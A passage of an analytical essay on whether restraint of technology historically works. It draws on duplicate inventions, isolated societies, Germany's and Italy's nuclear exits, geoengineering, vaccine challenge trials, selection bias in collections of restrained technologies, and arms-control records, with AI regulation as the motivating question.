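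"Only just behind" here means about 15 years, which is short in the history of technology but longer than the ten-year moratorium on heritable editing that scientists proposed in 2025. So the study supports the view that useful inventions are rarely delayed by centuries. It does not show that their dates are fixed to within a decade, which is the precision a forecaster needs when considering a short delay.

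Some inventions took much longer. Besides anaesthesia, Tabarrok lists the stethoscope and reinforced concrete as very late, and canning and the Jacquard loom, which weaves patterns automatically, as quite late. When he first wrote about "ideas behind their time", in 2010, his examples included the randomised clinical trial. Jason Crawford has asked similar questions about the bicycle and the threshing machine. In *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* (Roots of Progress), he argues that a late invention needs an explanation only if the wait was abnormally long.

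The flying shuttle is a good candidate for an invention that could have come earlier. For thousands of years, weavers passed the shuttle carrying the thread through the loom by hand, and wide cloth often needed two people. In 1733 the Englishman John Kay patented a loom on which one weaver could pull a cord to send the shuttle along a track and back. His device was mostly wood and cord and used no new science. A shortage of yarn may explain some of the delay, since hand spinners already struggled to supply enough and a faster loom would have made the shortage worse. It hardly explains all of it, though, because yarn was still scarce when weavers adopted Kay's invention.

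Explanations like this one expose a weakness in all estimates of waiting time. Tabarrok notes that some ideas that seem late turn out to have needed an earlier invention. Each such discovery shortens the measured wait. A determined historian can probably find a missing requirement for almost any late invention, and the more requirements the historian accepts, the shorter the waits will seem.

Using Claude does not remove the problem, because the model learned about these inventions from histories written by people who already knew when each one appeared. But Potter published the full prompt and output for each invention, so specialists can check the requirements one by one. In a stricter test, people would list the requirements for technologies that do not yet exist, then record how long each technology took to arrive after its requirements were met.

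### Comparing isolated societies

Kelly writes that convincing proof of inevitability would require running history more than once and getting the same result. Societies that developed without contact are the closest thing to that experiment, and Barnett and colleagues use them as evidence in the Mechanize essay. When Spanish soldiers reached the Aztec capital in 1519, they found a large city with markets, temples and canals. People in the Americas had independently developed farming, writing and accurate calendars. These similarities are striking because their ancestors and those of the Spaniards had separated more than ten thousand years earlier.

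Similarities between Aztec and Old World societies support the view that large farming societies tend to solve some problems in similar ways. But a list of similarities, like a list of duplicate discoveries, leaves out the differences. The Aztecs had no iron tools, although people in the Old World had been smelting iron for well over two thousand years. They also had no wheeled vehicles, which had been in use across much of Eurasia for about five thousand years. Broad descriptions also hide differences. "Writing" covers both an alphabet and the mostly pictorial Aztec script, so the societies look more alike than they would if we compared particular writing systems.

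The whole gap should not count as evidence against a common sequence, because cities appeared later in Mexico than in Mesopotamia and the two societies had not had the same amount of time. The later start helps the claim about order but weakens the claim about timing. If a sequence can start thousands of years later in one place than in another, knowing that it exists is little help in predicting when any step will happen.

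The wheel has caused the most argument, because people in ancient Mexico clearly understood the principle but, as far as archaeologists can tell, never built carts. They made small clay animals that rolled on wheels, centuries before the Aztec empire. Drago's objection to the Mechanize essay is based on this difference between knowing the principle and building vehicles. Ogburn, who thought the steamboat was very hard to avoid, was much less sure about the wheel. He thought people had very probably invented it only once, and doubted that anyone could yet explain why. Whether the clay figures refute him depends on whether a forecaster counts the principle or the vehicle as the invention.

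People commonly explain the missing carts by saying that Mexico had no horses or oxen to pull them and that much of the country is mountainous. The lack of animals is a strong explanation, because a cart is far less useful if people have to drag it. Terrain explains less, since the Maya built long raised roads across the flat land of Yucatán. Neither explanation covers handcarts and wheelbarrows, which need no animals. But wheelbarrows became common in Europe only in the Middle Ages, more than four thousand years after the first carts, so their absence from Mexico is not so surprising. The wheelbarrow is another example of a simple, useful device that Europeans could have made much earlier.

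The case is consistent with the idea that inventions appear once their requirements are met. It shows that those requirements can include local animals and roads as well as technical knowledge, so people may understand the wheel and use it only on figurines. The case is also a poor precedent for restraint, because there is no evidence that anyone in Mexico proposed carts and was refused.

Modern science offers tests with better records. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger of scientists divided by the First World War. After the war began, the share of their citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 percent. Before 1914, the titles of American papers were about as similar to those from Germany and its allies as to other American ones. The American titles then became less similar to those from Germany's side every year until the war ended. Both groups started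 with the same knowledge, so this is evidence that isolated researchers do not simply continue along the same path. Some of the change may reflect the warring countries' different needs, and topics can diverge even where researchers eventually reach the same major results.

The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. In 1990 the American mathematician Persi Diaconis said a Soviet colleague had helped him with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Nobody he had asked in America could solve it, but Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems. But the total number of papers and citations in American mathematics changed little after the Soviet Union collapsed. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have already crossed the border, or that mathematicians on both sides may have found them independently. He would like someone to check how many of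 the 100 most cited Soviet papers that stayed unknown abroad had an American equivalent. That would test his distinction between the trunk and the twigs much better than anecdotes can.

### Using these records in a forecast

All of these records start from things that someone discovered or built, so Potter's list could not include an invention that people successfully prevented. Most of the inventions on it also met no organised attempt to stop them. His shares therefore don't measure how often restraint fails, even setting aside the selection bias that affects records of abandoned projects. The case of Bell and Gray shows that stopping one inventor may achieve little, but not what would have happened if the law had bound them both.

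The records are more useful for estimating when a technology would have arrived without opposition, which a forecaster needs to know to measure delay. Suppose a feasible technology would have a 10 percent chance of arriving each year if nobody opposed it. It would still have a 35 percent chance of not arriving in the first ten years, so its absence over that decade would be weak evidence that a ban imposed at the start had worked. The chance of it not arriving in 30 years would be only 4 percent. If it had still not arrived by then, probably either the ban was working or the forecaster had misjudged how feasible or attractive the technology was.

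Merton's point about numbers suggests how a restriction could work without stopping everyone. Suppose the annual chance of success is 10 percent without a restriction and is proportional to the effort people make. The probability that nobody succeeds within 20 years is then 12 percent. It rises to 36 percent if a restriction halves the effort, and to 82 percent if it removes nine-tenths. Duplicate inventions can help a forecaster estimate the annual chance without a restriction, but estimating how much effort a restriction removes requires cases in which people met real opposition.

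## What records of resisted and abandoned technologies show

Forecasters can find cases of real opposition in three collections. AI Impacts runs a project on "resisted technological temptations", Maas keeps a longlist of technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned, and Grace included a shorter list in her essay on slowing down AI. All of them wanted to know whether anyone could restrain AI, so they looked for technologies that people had held back from. None started with a set of technologies that people might have restrained and counted how many they did restrain.

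### Three overlapping collections

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has the strictest rule for what counts as a case. The group looks for situations where an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but didn't pursue it because of worries about harms that would not directly affect that actor. This leaves out a government that gives up a weapon for fear of provoking an attack on itself. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching written work, then pick a promising one and answer a set of questions about it. When AI Impacts last edited the project page, in October 2023, it had not yet published the questions, so nobody outside the group could apply them to the same cases.

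AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists 11 plausible cases that the group had not investigated, in addition to three that it had: nuclear power, geoengineering, and trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The 11 range from airships, which aeroplanes mostly replaced, to the dietary restrictions found in most cultures.

Maas's longlist is far bigger and looser. In online comments, Maas put it at about 160 candidate cases and said many needed much more investigation. He rated each case for how strong the restraint was and how well its lessons transfer to advanced AI, ratings he calls subjective. He also counts delays from any cause, so he includes the flying shuttle, which nobody was trying to hold back.

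Grace lists ten technologies that she guesses have substantial economic value, and whose research or uptake appears drastically slower than it could be because of concern about safety or ethics. The entries differ enormously in scope, from fracking to "much of science about humans". She included the latter partly because ethics and data-protection rules had accounted for perhaps more than half of the effort in a survey she ran.

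A technology's appearance in all three collections does not amount to three independent pieces of evidence. Grace says she took some inspiration from Maas's spreadsheet and from GPT-3, an early language model. She also works at AI Impacts, and nine of her ten entries have a counterpart on the AI Impacts page.

### Nuclear power

AI Impacts treats nuclear power as a resisted temptation only in some countries. France, which gets about 70 percent of its electricity from reactors, did not resist it. The group dates the resistance from 1964 in the United States, 1987 in Italy and 2011 in Germany. The US date is the year local protests ended plans for a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay, California.

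The nuclear study in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates what reactors would cost under different regulation, and from that, what the United States gave up. Electricity from a new American plant costs around $150 per megawatt-hour, and construction accounts for about 80 percent of that. South Korea builds reactors for a quarter of the American price. At Korean construction prices, the electricity would therefore cost 150 × (0.2 + 0.8/4), or $60 per megawatt-hour. AI Impacts then assumes that well-regulated nuclear power would be $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. If a fifth of American generation (800 million megawatt-hours a year) switched from coal to nuclear, the country would save $16 billion a year, and cleaner air would prevent about 20,000 deaths.

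The answer depends heavily on which fuel nuclear power would replace. If it replaced natural gas, the direct saving would be marginal and it would prevent about 2,000 deaths. American utilities burned much less coal in 2022 than in 2010, so the coal comparison fits the past better than the present. The cost data AI Impacts uses also put large new solar farms at $29 to $42 per megawatt-hour, well below the cost of the Korean-style reactor, although solar power needs storage or backup. Nuclear power was probably a strong temptation in 1985 and a weaker one by 2020.

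The American case is also unclear as an example of restraint, because the United States may have obstructed nuclear power without deciding to refuse it. Regulators kept adding safety rules, some of them while plants were under construction. Reactors started in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those started in the 1960s, and cost nine times as much. AI Impacts doesn't know whether activists planned this or whether the regulator had no incentive to see plants finished.

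Germany and Italy deliberately gave up nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Angela Merkel's government chose to close every German reactor. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing the first half of them cost $1.6 billion a year in extra operating costs and $1.8 billion a year in climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The estimated benefit from avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of accidents was about $0.2 billion a year. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and the country had shut all four of its plants by 1990. The estimate for Italy is much weaker because it comes from a government that wanted to build reactors, which in 2008 put the total cost of the decision at over €50 billion. AI Impacts converts this to €1.8 billion a year, although €50 billion spread over the 21 years since the referendum would be nearer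 €2.4 billion a year.

Italy has changed its decision several times since. A record that closed in 2007 would show a refusal that had lasted twenty years. A record that closed in 2010 would show a government planning new reactors, and by 2012 it would show a second refusal, after 94 percent of voters rejected the plan. In September 2026 the Italian Senate gave final approval, by 81 votes to 51, to a law that prepares for a return to nuclear power (ABC News, *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy*, 2026). The law doesn't authorise any reactor. The government has a year to write rules on licensing, safety and waste, the country still has no permanent store for its old waste, and an energy adviser quoted by ABC News expects little interest from private investors. Italy's political refusal has largely ended, but the country could easily go another decade without a working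 reactor.

ABC News also reports that Italy is one of Europe's largest consumers of nuclear electricity generated in neighbouring countries. Italians rejected the plants but kept using the power, so a forecaster should not count Italy as a country that did without nuclear energy.

In the United States, the Vogtle plant in Georgia started up two new reactors in 2023 and 2024. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, they were seven years late and cost double the original estimate. The company Constellation plans to spend $1.6 billion on reviving a closed reactor at Three Mile Island, next to the one that partly melted down in 1979, and Microsoft has signed a 20-year contract for the power. The demand for data centres has made nuclear power more attractive. But people also predicted a "nuclear renaissance" some two decades ago, and the Cato Institute (2025) says it produced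 few orders, all of which went badly wrong.

AI Impacts listed Belgium and Taiwan among the countries phasing out nuclear power in 2023. In May 2025, Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law, while Taiwan shut its last reactor.

### Geoengineering

Geoengineering means deliberately changing the climate on a large scale to counteract global warming. AI Impacts studied the most widely discussed method, spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. It estimates a direct cost of $1–10 billion a year and a global benefit of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, which makes geoengineering look like an extraordinary temptation.

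No single actor would receive the whole global benefit, though. AI Impacts estimates that a large country would gain about $10 billion a year, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the global figure. A coastal city could protect itself for the same money or less by building levees. For an oil company, the net gain looks marginal. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts' summary of all three studies, calls this uncertainty about who could capture the value the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. If few actors could geoengineer alone, the fact that nobody has done so is weaker evidence of self-control.

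Governments also had little to lose by waiting, because the particles would take effect within months or years and most of the damage from warming is still to come. AI Impacts is therefore not surprised that nobody has deployed the technology, but it finds the lack of research harder to explain.

Climate scientists observed a taboo on publishing about geoengineering until the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen broke it in 2006. The number of papers then rose from one or two a year to more than 50 in 2009. But AI Impacts wrote in March 2023 that nobody was running an experiment in the stratosphere and that two attempts since 2010 had come to nothing. It attributes this to opposition from most climate scientists, which discourages funders, and to environmental groups' campaigns against particular experiments. Patent disputes may also have contributed, since the reading list in New Consensus' *Past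 SAI experiments* includes a 2012 *Nature* article on the cancellation of a geoengineering experiment "amid patent row". Whether nobody was working outdoors also depends on what counts as an experiment, because the start-up Make Sunsets released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022 but measured very little.

Restraint on experiments is now weakening unevenly. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) reports that many American state legislatures introduced bills between 2024 and 2026 to ban or strictly regulate outdoor research and deployment. Harvard researchers who had hoped since 2015 to release chalk particles gave up in 2024. That year, a University of Washington team began spraying salt particles over the sea from an old aircraft carrier at Alameda, California, to test a different method, which brightens clouds. According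 to the Academy, the city council did not know about the project until it appeared in The New York Times, and voted unanimously to halt it.

Yet Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* describes a growing number of small outdoor experiments, in which the less visible ones go ahead while public ones meet protests or cancellation. Records could therefore overstate restraint, because newspapers cover cancelled experiments but may miss the quiet ones.

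Funding for geoengineering has changed more than the experiments have. Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, from a group that campaigns against the technology, lists about €127 million in funding for 2025. Roughly half came from the British research agency ARIA, and another €50 million went to the start-up Stardust. Stardust wants governments as customers, according to Young's *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026). In October 2026, more than 250 people attended a summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik, which Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) presents as a tentative sign that the field is becoming respectable.

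Nobody has yet tried to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Kushnir (2026), in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, wrote in December that the world had not decided whether to use the technology. Sources also disagree about when the idea began. AI Impacts counts from 1974, when it says someone first proposed it, but Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, dates the first papers to the 1960s. A forecaster could therefore record three outcomes for geoengineering: the taboo on papers collapsed after three or four decades, the restraint on experiments is giving way, and the restraint on deployment still holds, though there has been little temptation to break it.

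### Vaccine challenge trials

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate thousands of people and wait to see who catches the disease. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately infect a small number of volunteers, which can give an answer much sooner. AI Impacts dates resistance to challenge trials from 1974, when an American law created institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on people. It attributes the rarity of these trials to ethical concerns that the boards enforce. A board is much more likely to be blamed for approving a harmful trial than for deaths that a faster trial might have prevented.

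During the Covid-19 pandemic, nobody ran a challenge trial of a Covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts estimates the value forgone at $1–10 trillion and between 100,000 and a million lives, though its summary gives only "many thousands of lives and billions or trillions of dollars". Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study which found that challenge trials would have sped up licensing by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life, or 720,000 years for each month. If each person who died lost about ten years of life, a one-month gain would have prevented about 72,000 deaths and an eight-month gain 576,000. So the AI Impacts range for lives is plausible only if the trials would have sped up licensing by at least two months.

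As with geoengineering, the people who could have run the trials would not have gained most of this value. AI Impacts doubts that Pfizer or Moderna could have earned much more by selling two months earlier. It also thinks a company that defied regulators by infecting volunteers might not have survived. A company that held back was therefore protecting itself. The restraint came from review boards and regulators, which had no profits to give up.

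Researchers never entirely stopped running challenge trials. AI Impacts counts at least 60 between 1970 and 2018, and PharmaVoice reports that about 30 now start each year, or about 2 percent of infectious-disease trials. The two counts probably differ in coverage, so the increase may be smaller than it looks. In 2026, researchers in Singapore gave five volunteers a weakened dengue virus (CNA, *Five adult volunteers infected with weakened dengue virus as part of Singapore study*, 2026), and Chin's *A Canadian first* (2026) described Canada's first influenza challenge study. MUSICC, a consortium led by Imperial College London, was recruiting for its second coronavirus study in August.

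Ethical doubts about challenge studies remain. Kestelyn's *Balancing altruism, risk and ethics* surveyed students of medicine and public health in Vietnam, who found such studies less acceptable than ordinary trials but cautiously supported them if volunteers had good safeguards.

The earlier refusal still matters despite the growth since 2020. Most of the value of a quick Covid vaccine lay in the first year, so a delay had nearly the same effect as a permanent ban. By contrast, a country that changes its mind about nuclear power after forty years can still get most of the future benefits.

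The table gives the verdict for the same technologies at two closing dates.

| Technology and stage | Earlier closing date | Later closing date |
|---|---|---|
| Italy: building new reactors | 2010: the government is planning them | 2012: voters have refused them again |
| Italy: political refusal of nuclear power | 2012: firmly in place | 2026: parliament has passed a law preparing for a return |
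| Germany: giving up nuclear power | 2010: the government has reversed an earlier phase-out | 2023: the last reactors have shut |
| United States: completing a reactor begun after 1978 | 2022: none | 2024: two |
| Geoengineering: published papers | 2005: one or two a year | 2009: more than 50 |
| Geoengineering: outdoor experiments | Early 2023: none in the stratosphere | 2026: small ones increasing, with no large-scale use |
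| Coronavirus challenge studies | 2020: none | 2026: a consortium is recruiting for its second |

A later closing date usually makes restraint look weaker, as the earlier hazard-rate arithmetic would suggest. But it makes restraint look stronger in Germany, and also in Italy when the date moves from 2010 to 2012. So a forecaster can't correct for an early closing date simply by assuming every restraint will fail.

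### Sorting Maas's cases by cause

Maas's cases cover a wider range of motives. His Verfassungsblog essay lists ten groups of technologies that people deliberately abandoned or chose not to pursue, but he names risk or a treaty as a cause in only three. He gives a different cause for some of the others and no cause for several. He says that restraint appears to have reflected genuine concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public pressure only "in a few cases". The table below sorts some of his examples by main cause. Several placements are debatable, because he gives no cause for Project West Ford and groups the Excalibur laser with the cases of risk and treaties.

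| Main cause | Examples | Evidence that people can choose restraint? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk or ethics | American nuclear-powered cruise missiles (with treaty commitments); nuclear-powered aircraft (with cost) | Yes, if the other cause would not have ended the project anyway |
| Treaty | Weather modification in the Vietnam War | Yes, if the treaty came before the decision to stop |
| Cost, or a better alternative | Project West Ford, which put copper needles in orbit to reflect radio signals; a ten-year American programme to build thinking machines | Little |
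| Infighting | French hovertrains; delays to early Soviet missiles and to India's nuclear weapons | Little, though it shows that nothing forces a valuable technology through |
| Doubtful feasibility | Excalibur, a laser powered by a nuclear explosion | None |
| No decision to hold back | Mechanical sawmills in England; early neural networks | None |

People chose restraint only if they could have pursued a technology, had some reason to want it, and stopped because of a concern or an agreement. A useful test is whether they would have gone ahead without that concern or agreement. Nobody can observe this directly, but letters, budgets and meeting minutes often help answer the question.

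The weather case shows why dates matter. Maas writes that treaties led to the end of Vietnam-era weather control. American forces seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail from 1967 to 1972, but governments did not sign the treaty against hostile weather modification until 1977. The treaty can't have ended the operation, though it may well have prevented later programmes. Embarrassment after journalists exposed the cloud seeding better explains why it stopped.

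Excalibur, a laser that was part of the missile-defence plans of the 1980s, is harder to classify. Critics worried about its effect on treaties, but scientists also found that faulty instruments had exaggerated its test results. AI Impacts leaves it out of its resisted temptations and lists it separately, with AI winters, among other technologies that people failed to pursue despite an apparent incentive. So two collections made for a similar purpose classify the same laser differently. It adds one success to the count if coded as restraint, but should be excluded if coded as unworkable.

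The United States put Project West Ford's copper needles into orbit in 1963 despite astronomers' objections, and they reflected radio signals as planned. Communications satellites soon did this better, so anyone who counts the project as a case of restraint would need to explain why the military would have wanted more needles.

Delays caused by infighting or accident are poor evidence that a government could hold back a technology on purpose. According to Maas, English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Nobody in this account was trying to hold sawmills back, but the delay is still evidence against the Mechanize view that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist.

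Cost is the most misleading category, because opposition can make a technology expensive. American utilities stopped ordering reactors largely because of their price, which regulation had helped to raise. AI Impacts reports that reactors had been getting cheaper with each doubling of capacity until about 1970. When orders stopped, builders lost the practice that would have kept lowering costs. A historian who codes the American case as "too expensive" in 2000 would describe the final decision accurately but miss why reactors had become expensive.

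Two of Maas's examples are also less persuasive than when he published the essay in August 2022. He cites neural networks, which researchers may have neglected for decades, and the American programme for thinking machines, which lost its funding in the early 1990s. ChatGPT came out three months after the essay. The programme was still cancelled, but nobody would now cite it as evidence that people turned down machines that converse.

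### How records distort the share of successes

Maas thinks his survey may undercount restraint. Even if every listed case were coded correctly, the survey could still miss others. A technology that somebody proposed but nobody built leaves at most a few memoranda, which governments may keep secret. An idea that nobody proposed, because everyone knew a committee would refuse it, may leave no trace.

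Hindsight also removes cases from the record because, as Maas noticed, people tend to assume that a cancelled project could never have worked. They are sometimes right, but when they are wrong, the record omits a real choice to stop. Unbuilt machines are especially likely to be left out, because nobody had the chance to show that they worked.

These lists have the opposite bias. Grace, Maas and AI Impacts were looking for cases of restraint, so they had no reason to collect failed attempts at it. In the 1970s, for example, opponents of in vitro fertilisation campaigned against it, and the United States government withheld funding for research on it. The first baby conceived this way was born in Britain in 1978, and the procedure is now routine. None of Grace's ten entries is about a failed campaign like this one. AI Impacts does mention in passing that the Soviet Union secretly continued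 research on biological weapons, so a state can appear on a list of restraints while breaking the rule that put it there.

If historians record successful and failed attempts at restraint at different rates, the record can misstate how often restraint works. Suppose that people contested 100 technologies and restrained 40 of them, a success rate of 40 percent. If historians record 30 percent of the restraints and 90 percent of the failures, the record contains 12 restraints and 54 failures, and restraint seems to work 18 percent of the time. If the recording rates are reversed, the record contains 36 restraints and 18 failures, and restraint seems to work 67 percent of the time.

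The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

recorded odds of restraint = true odds × (recording rate for restraints ÷ recording rate for failures)

Here the true odds are 40 to 60. Dividing them by three gives 12 to 54, or 18 percent, and multiplying them by three gives 36 to 18, or 67 percent. Collecting more cases doesn't help, because a record of 10,000 technologies with the same recording rates would give the same percentages. A forecaster who knew the ratio of the two rates could reverse the calculation, but nobody knows it. If restraints could be anywhere from a third to three times as likely as failures to enter the record, a record in which half the technologies were restrained is compatible with a true share anywhere from 25 to 75 percent.

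Misclassification also changes the share of technologies counted as restrained. If historians wrongly dismiss 10 of the 40 restrained technologies as unworkable, the share falls from 40 out of 100 to 30 out of 90, or 33 percent. If they instead count 20 unworkable machines as restrained, it rises to 60 out of 120, or 50 percent.

### Evidence without a denominator

These three collections, including Maas's 160 cases, give no base rate for restraint because they don't count all contested technologies. Like Ogburn and Thomas, who listed only duplicate discoveries, the compilers collected only cases of restraint. In the formula, their recording rate for failed restraint is close to zero, so restraint would make up close to 100 percent of recorded cases whether people restrained half of all contested technologies or one in a thousand.

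A base rate of restraint should count only technologies that were feasible, that somebody wanted and that somebody else tried to stop. Grace observes that the world "barely pursues any technologies", but most possible machines are worthless, and counting them would push the rate towards 100 percent.

The collections do show that restraint sometimes happens. Germany's exit from nuclear power is enough to refute the claim that no society can give up a valuable technology because of its risks. Germany had working reactors and skilled operators, and its government knowingly accepted a cost of billions of euros a year. Italy's refusal of nuclear power lasted nearly four decades. But each country made its own decision while others kept building reactors. Restraint on geoengineering and challenge trials extended across borders, but the temptation was weaker because the people who could act would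 have received so little of the benefit.

The studies also show where people applied pressure. Opponents of geoengineering blocked experiments long before any government had to decide on deployment, which left governments without results to base a decision on. This is useful to someone designing a restriction, but it doesn't show how often such restrictions work.

### Sampling technologies before knowing the outcome

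Medical researchers usually measure how often a disease is fatal by enrolling patients at diagnosis and following them, because a sample of only those who died would give a death rate of 100 percent. A forecaster can avoid the same error by picking a past date, listing the technologies that people then called inevitable, and tracking what happened to all of them.

Researchers must first choose the sources and dates, such as every issue of certain magazines, or every parliamentary debate on new technology, from 1970 to 1975. They then record each technology that a speaker or writer called inevitable or unstoppable and that somebody else opposed. Before anyone looks up what happened, a panel rates how feasible and valuable each technology seemed on the evidence of the time. Another researcher then checks the outcomes after, say, 10, 30 and 50 years, and codes the causes. Restraints that still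 hold stay in the sample as censored cases.

This would remove most of the bias from obscure or forgotten cases, because a failed prediction is as easy to find in an old magazine as a successful one. The remaining uncertainty would be sampling error. With 100 technologies and a true share of 40 percent, the estimate would usually fall between 30 and 50 percent, a much narrower range than 18 to 67 percent.

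The sample would still miss secret projects. It would also include many technologies that enthusiasts called inevitable but that didn't work or that nobody wanted to buy. The panel's early ratings would help distinguish these failures from cases of restraint, but not perfectly. The result would apply only to technologies that people argued about in public, which may differ from those that governments restricted without much debate.

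In a first, informal attempt, Karpf reviewed Wired's old predictions about human cloning, rightly starting from what people said at the time and comparing it with what followed. He argues that people who called cloning "inevitable" had not established that it was, and used the word to shift the argument from whether to clone humans to when. This is a useful warning for anyone building a sample of such claims, since a speaker may call a technology inevitable because it is in trouble.

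Karpf picked cloning from the many futures Wired had imagined because he considered it one of the most instructive, and he already knew how it had ended. Wired's writers were also sure that shopping and music would move online, and they were right. A systematic study would cover every technology that the magazine called unstoppable between 1997 and 2002, including online shopping and music, and would drop the ones that nobody opposed. Karpf also quotes Andy Grove of Intel, who said in 1998, "Whatever can be done, will be done." No sample could test a claim that general, so the researcher would have to find out which technologies Grove and others had in mind.

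## Narrowing the class to comparable cases

A sample of technologies that people once called unstoppable would mix weapons with crops and consumer goods. A forecaster who cares about one kind of technology will prefer past cases that resemble it, but each added requirement for similarity leaves fewer cases. If 40 of 100 past restrictions held, the 40 percent rate is typically off by about 5 percentage points because of chance. With six cases, the typical error is about 20 points.

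Small classes also make it easier for a forecaster to get a preferred answer by choosing the class. Suppose that restrictions hold 40 percent of the time, whatever the technology. A class of six cases would have a 23 percent chance of including at most one restriction that held. A forecaster with ten separate classes of that size to choose from would have a 93 percent chance of finding at least one such class, and a 34 percent chance of finding one in which five or six restrictions held.

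Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, list 44 attempts to control weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Their list is better for estimating a success rate than the collections by Grace, Maas and AI Impacts because it includes failures, such as the medieval Church's ban on the crossbow. They mark three outcomes as unknown. Of the other 41 attempts, they rate 25 (61 percent) as at least generally successful, 12 failed, ended early or eventually collapsed, and four had partial or mixed results. The 61 percent covers only weapons that someone tried to control. Scharre and Lamberth call arms control the exception among states, so the chance that states will restrain any given weapon is lower.

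Narrower classes within this list have very different success rates. Eight of the attempts were bans on making or possessing a weapon, and seven of those succeeded (88 percent). Four were treaties that let states keep a weapon but limited how much of it they could have or deploy, and only one succeeded (25 percent). Someone forecasting a new treaty could cite either figure, and both depend on a few debatable judgments about what counts as a ban or a success. The seven successful bans include Tokugawa Japan's gun restrictions, which fell well short of a ban, and the 1997 landmine treaty, which Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left. The one successful limit is the series of American and Russian treaties on nuclear arsenals, the last of which expired in February 2026.

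### Conditions for a ban to hold

A forecaster can defend a narrow class more easily if there is reason to think its defining features affect the outcome. Sandberg proposes three such features after surveying past bans. He thinks bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure (or its use is obvious), when few people want it, and when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when people have strong incentives to get it, and when many parties are involved.

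In the Mechanize essay, Barnett and colleagues set the condition that a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage and has no good substitute. This overlaps with Sandberg's second condition, but they give no weight to whether anyone can see or punish a violation.

Scharre and Lamberth, who consider only weapons, combine the two approaches. They think states weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, and usually give more weight to its military value. Whether an agreement lasts depends on how clear its limits are, whether armies can keep to it in practice, whether rivals can check one another's compliance, and how many states must take part. Complete bans have worked better than rules about when a weapon may be used. Between the world wars, for example, states agreed on rules for submarine attacks on merchant ships but could not keep to them once war began.

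### Six restrictions compared

The American encryption controls of the 1990s applied only to exports. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, anyone could use encryption of any strength within the United States. The government wanted companies to include a "key recovery" feature, which would let the authorities read messages. It made products with this feature easy to export and others difficult, expecting that companies would not want to pay for separate domestic and export versions. Companies replied that they were losing sales to foreign rivals.

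The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* lists the steps in the government's subsequent retreat. The government relaxed the rules in 1998, announced in September 1999 that companies could export encryption of any strength to most customers after a technical review, and issued the final rules in January 2000. Sandberg attributes the failure of the controls to how easily code crosses borders. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that industry's warning about lost growth decided the matter, at least for the related policy of giving the state a means of decryption. The two explanations are compatible, since the controls cost American companies sales only because foreigners could get encryption elsewhere.

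Britain tried for much longer to keep its industrial machinery and skilled workers at home. Barnett and colleagues date the export ban to the early nineteenth century, but Parliament had already passed ten major laws of this kind between 1695 and 1799. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) studied Board of Trade records and concluded that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce between 1780 and 1843, despite officials' ingenuity. Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's article. The ban clearly failed to contain the technology, but that doesn't tell us how long it delayed factories abroad.

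Britain wanted its own mills to use the machines, and Americans were free to encrypt, so neither government was trying to do without the technology. These cases are therefore better evidence about keeping a technology from foreigners than about whether a society can refuse one.

Chemical weapons are an imperfect example of states refusing a technology. In 1899 states banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters, a method the ban's wording did not cover. A broader ban on use followed in 1925, and armies largely kept to it on the battlefields of the Second World War. Scharre and Lamberth think the main reason was fear of retaliation, since Germany used gas extensively in that war, but never against a power that could respond with gas. Decades later Syria's government, which had no such fear, used gas against its own people. The 1993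 convention added inspections and a ban on production.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no standing system of inspections. War on the Rocks explains that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the plant around it may contain trade secrets. Negotiations over inspections also failed because of disputes over biodefence and export controls. The Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on a large scale, but few states are thought to have biological weapons today, which Sandberg attributes partly to a strong taboo.

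States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had used them in battle. The Red Cross called this the first such ban on a weapon of military interest since states banned exploding bullets in 1868. The ban has held, but states gave up little by agreeing to it, because their armies may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily.

Genetically modified crops are harder to classify. The European Union has restricted them, and its farmers grow very few, but its livestock eat large amounts of imported modified soya. Farmers in the Americas grow modified crops on a huge scale. The restriction has therefore limited cultivation in Europe, but it has not kept modified crops out of the European food supply or prevented their use elsewhere.

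The table rates each case on Sandberg's three conditions and on the Mechanize condition.

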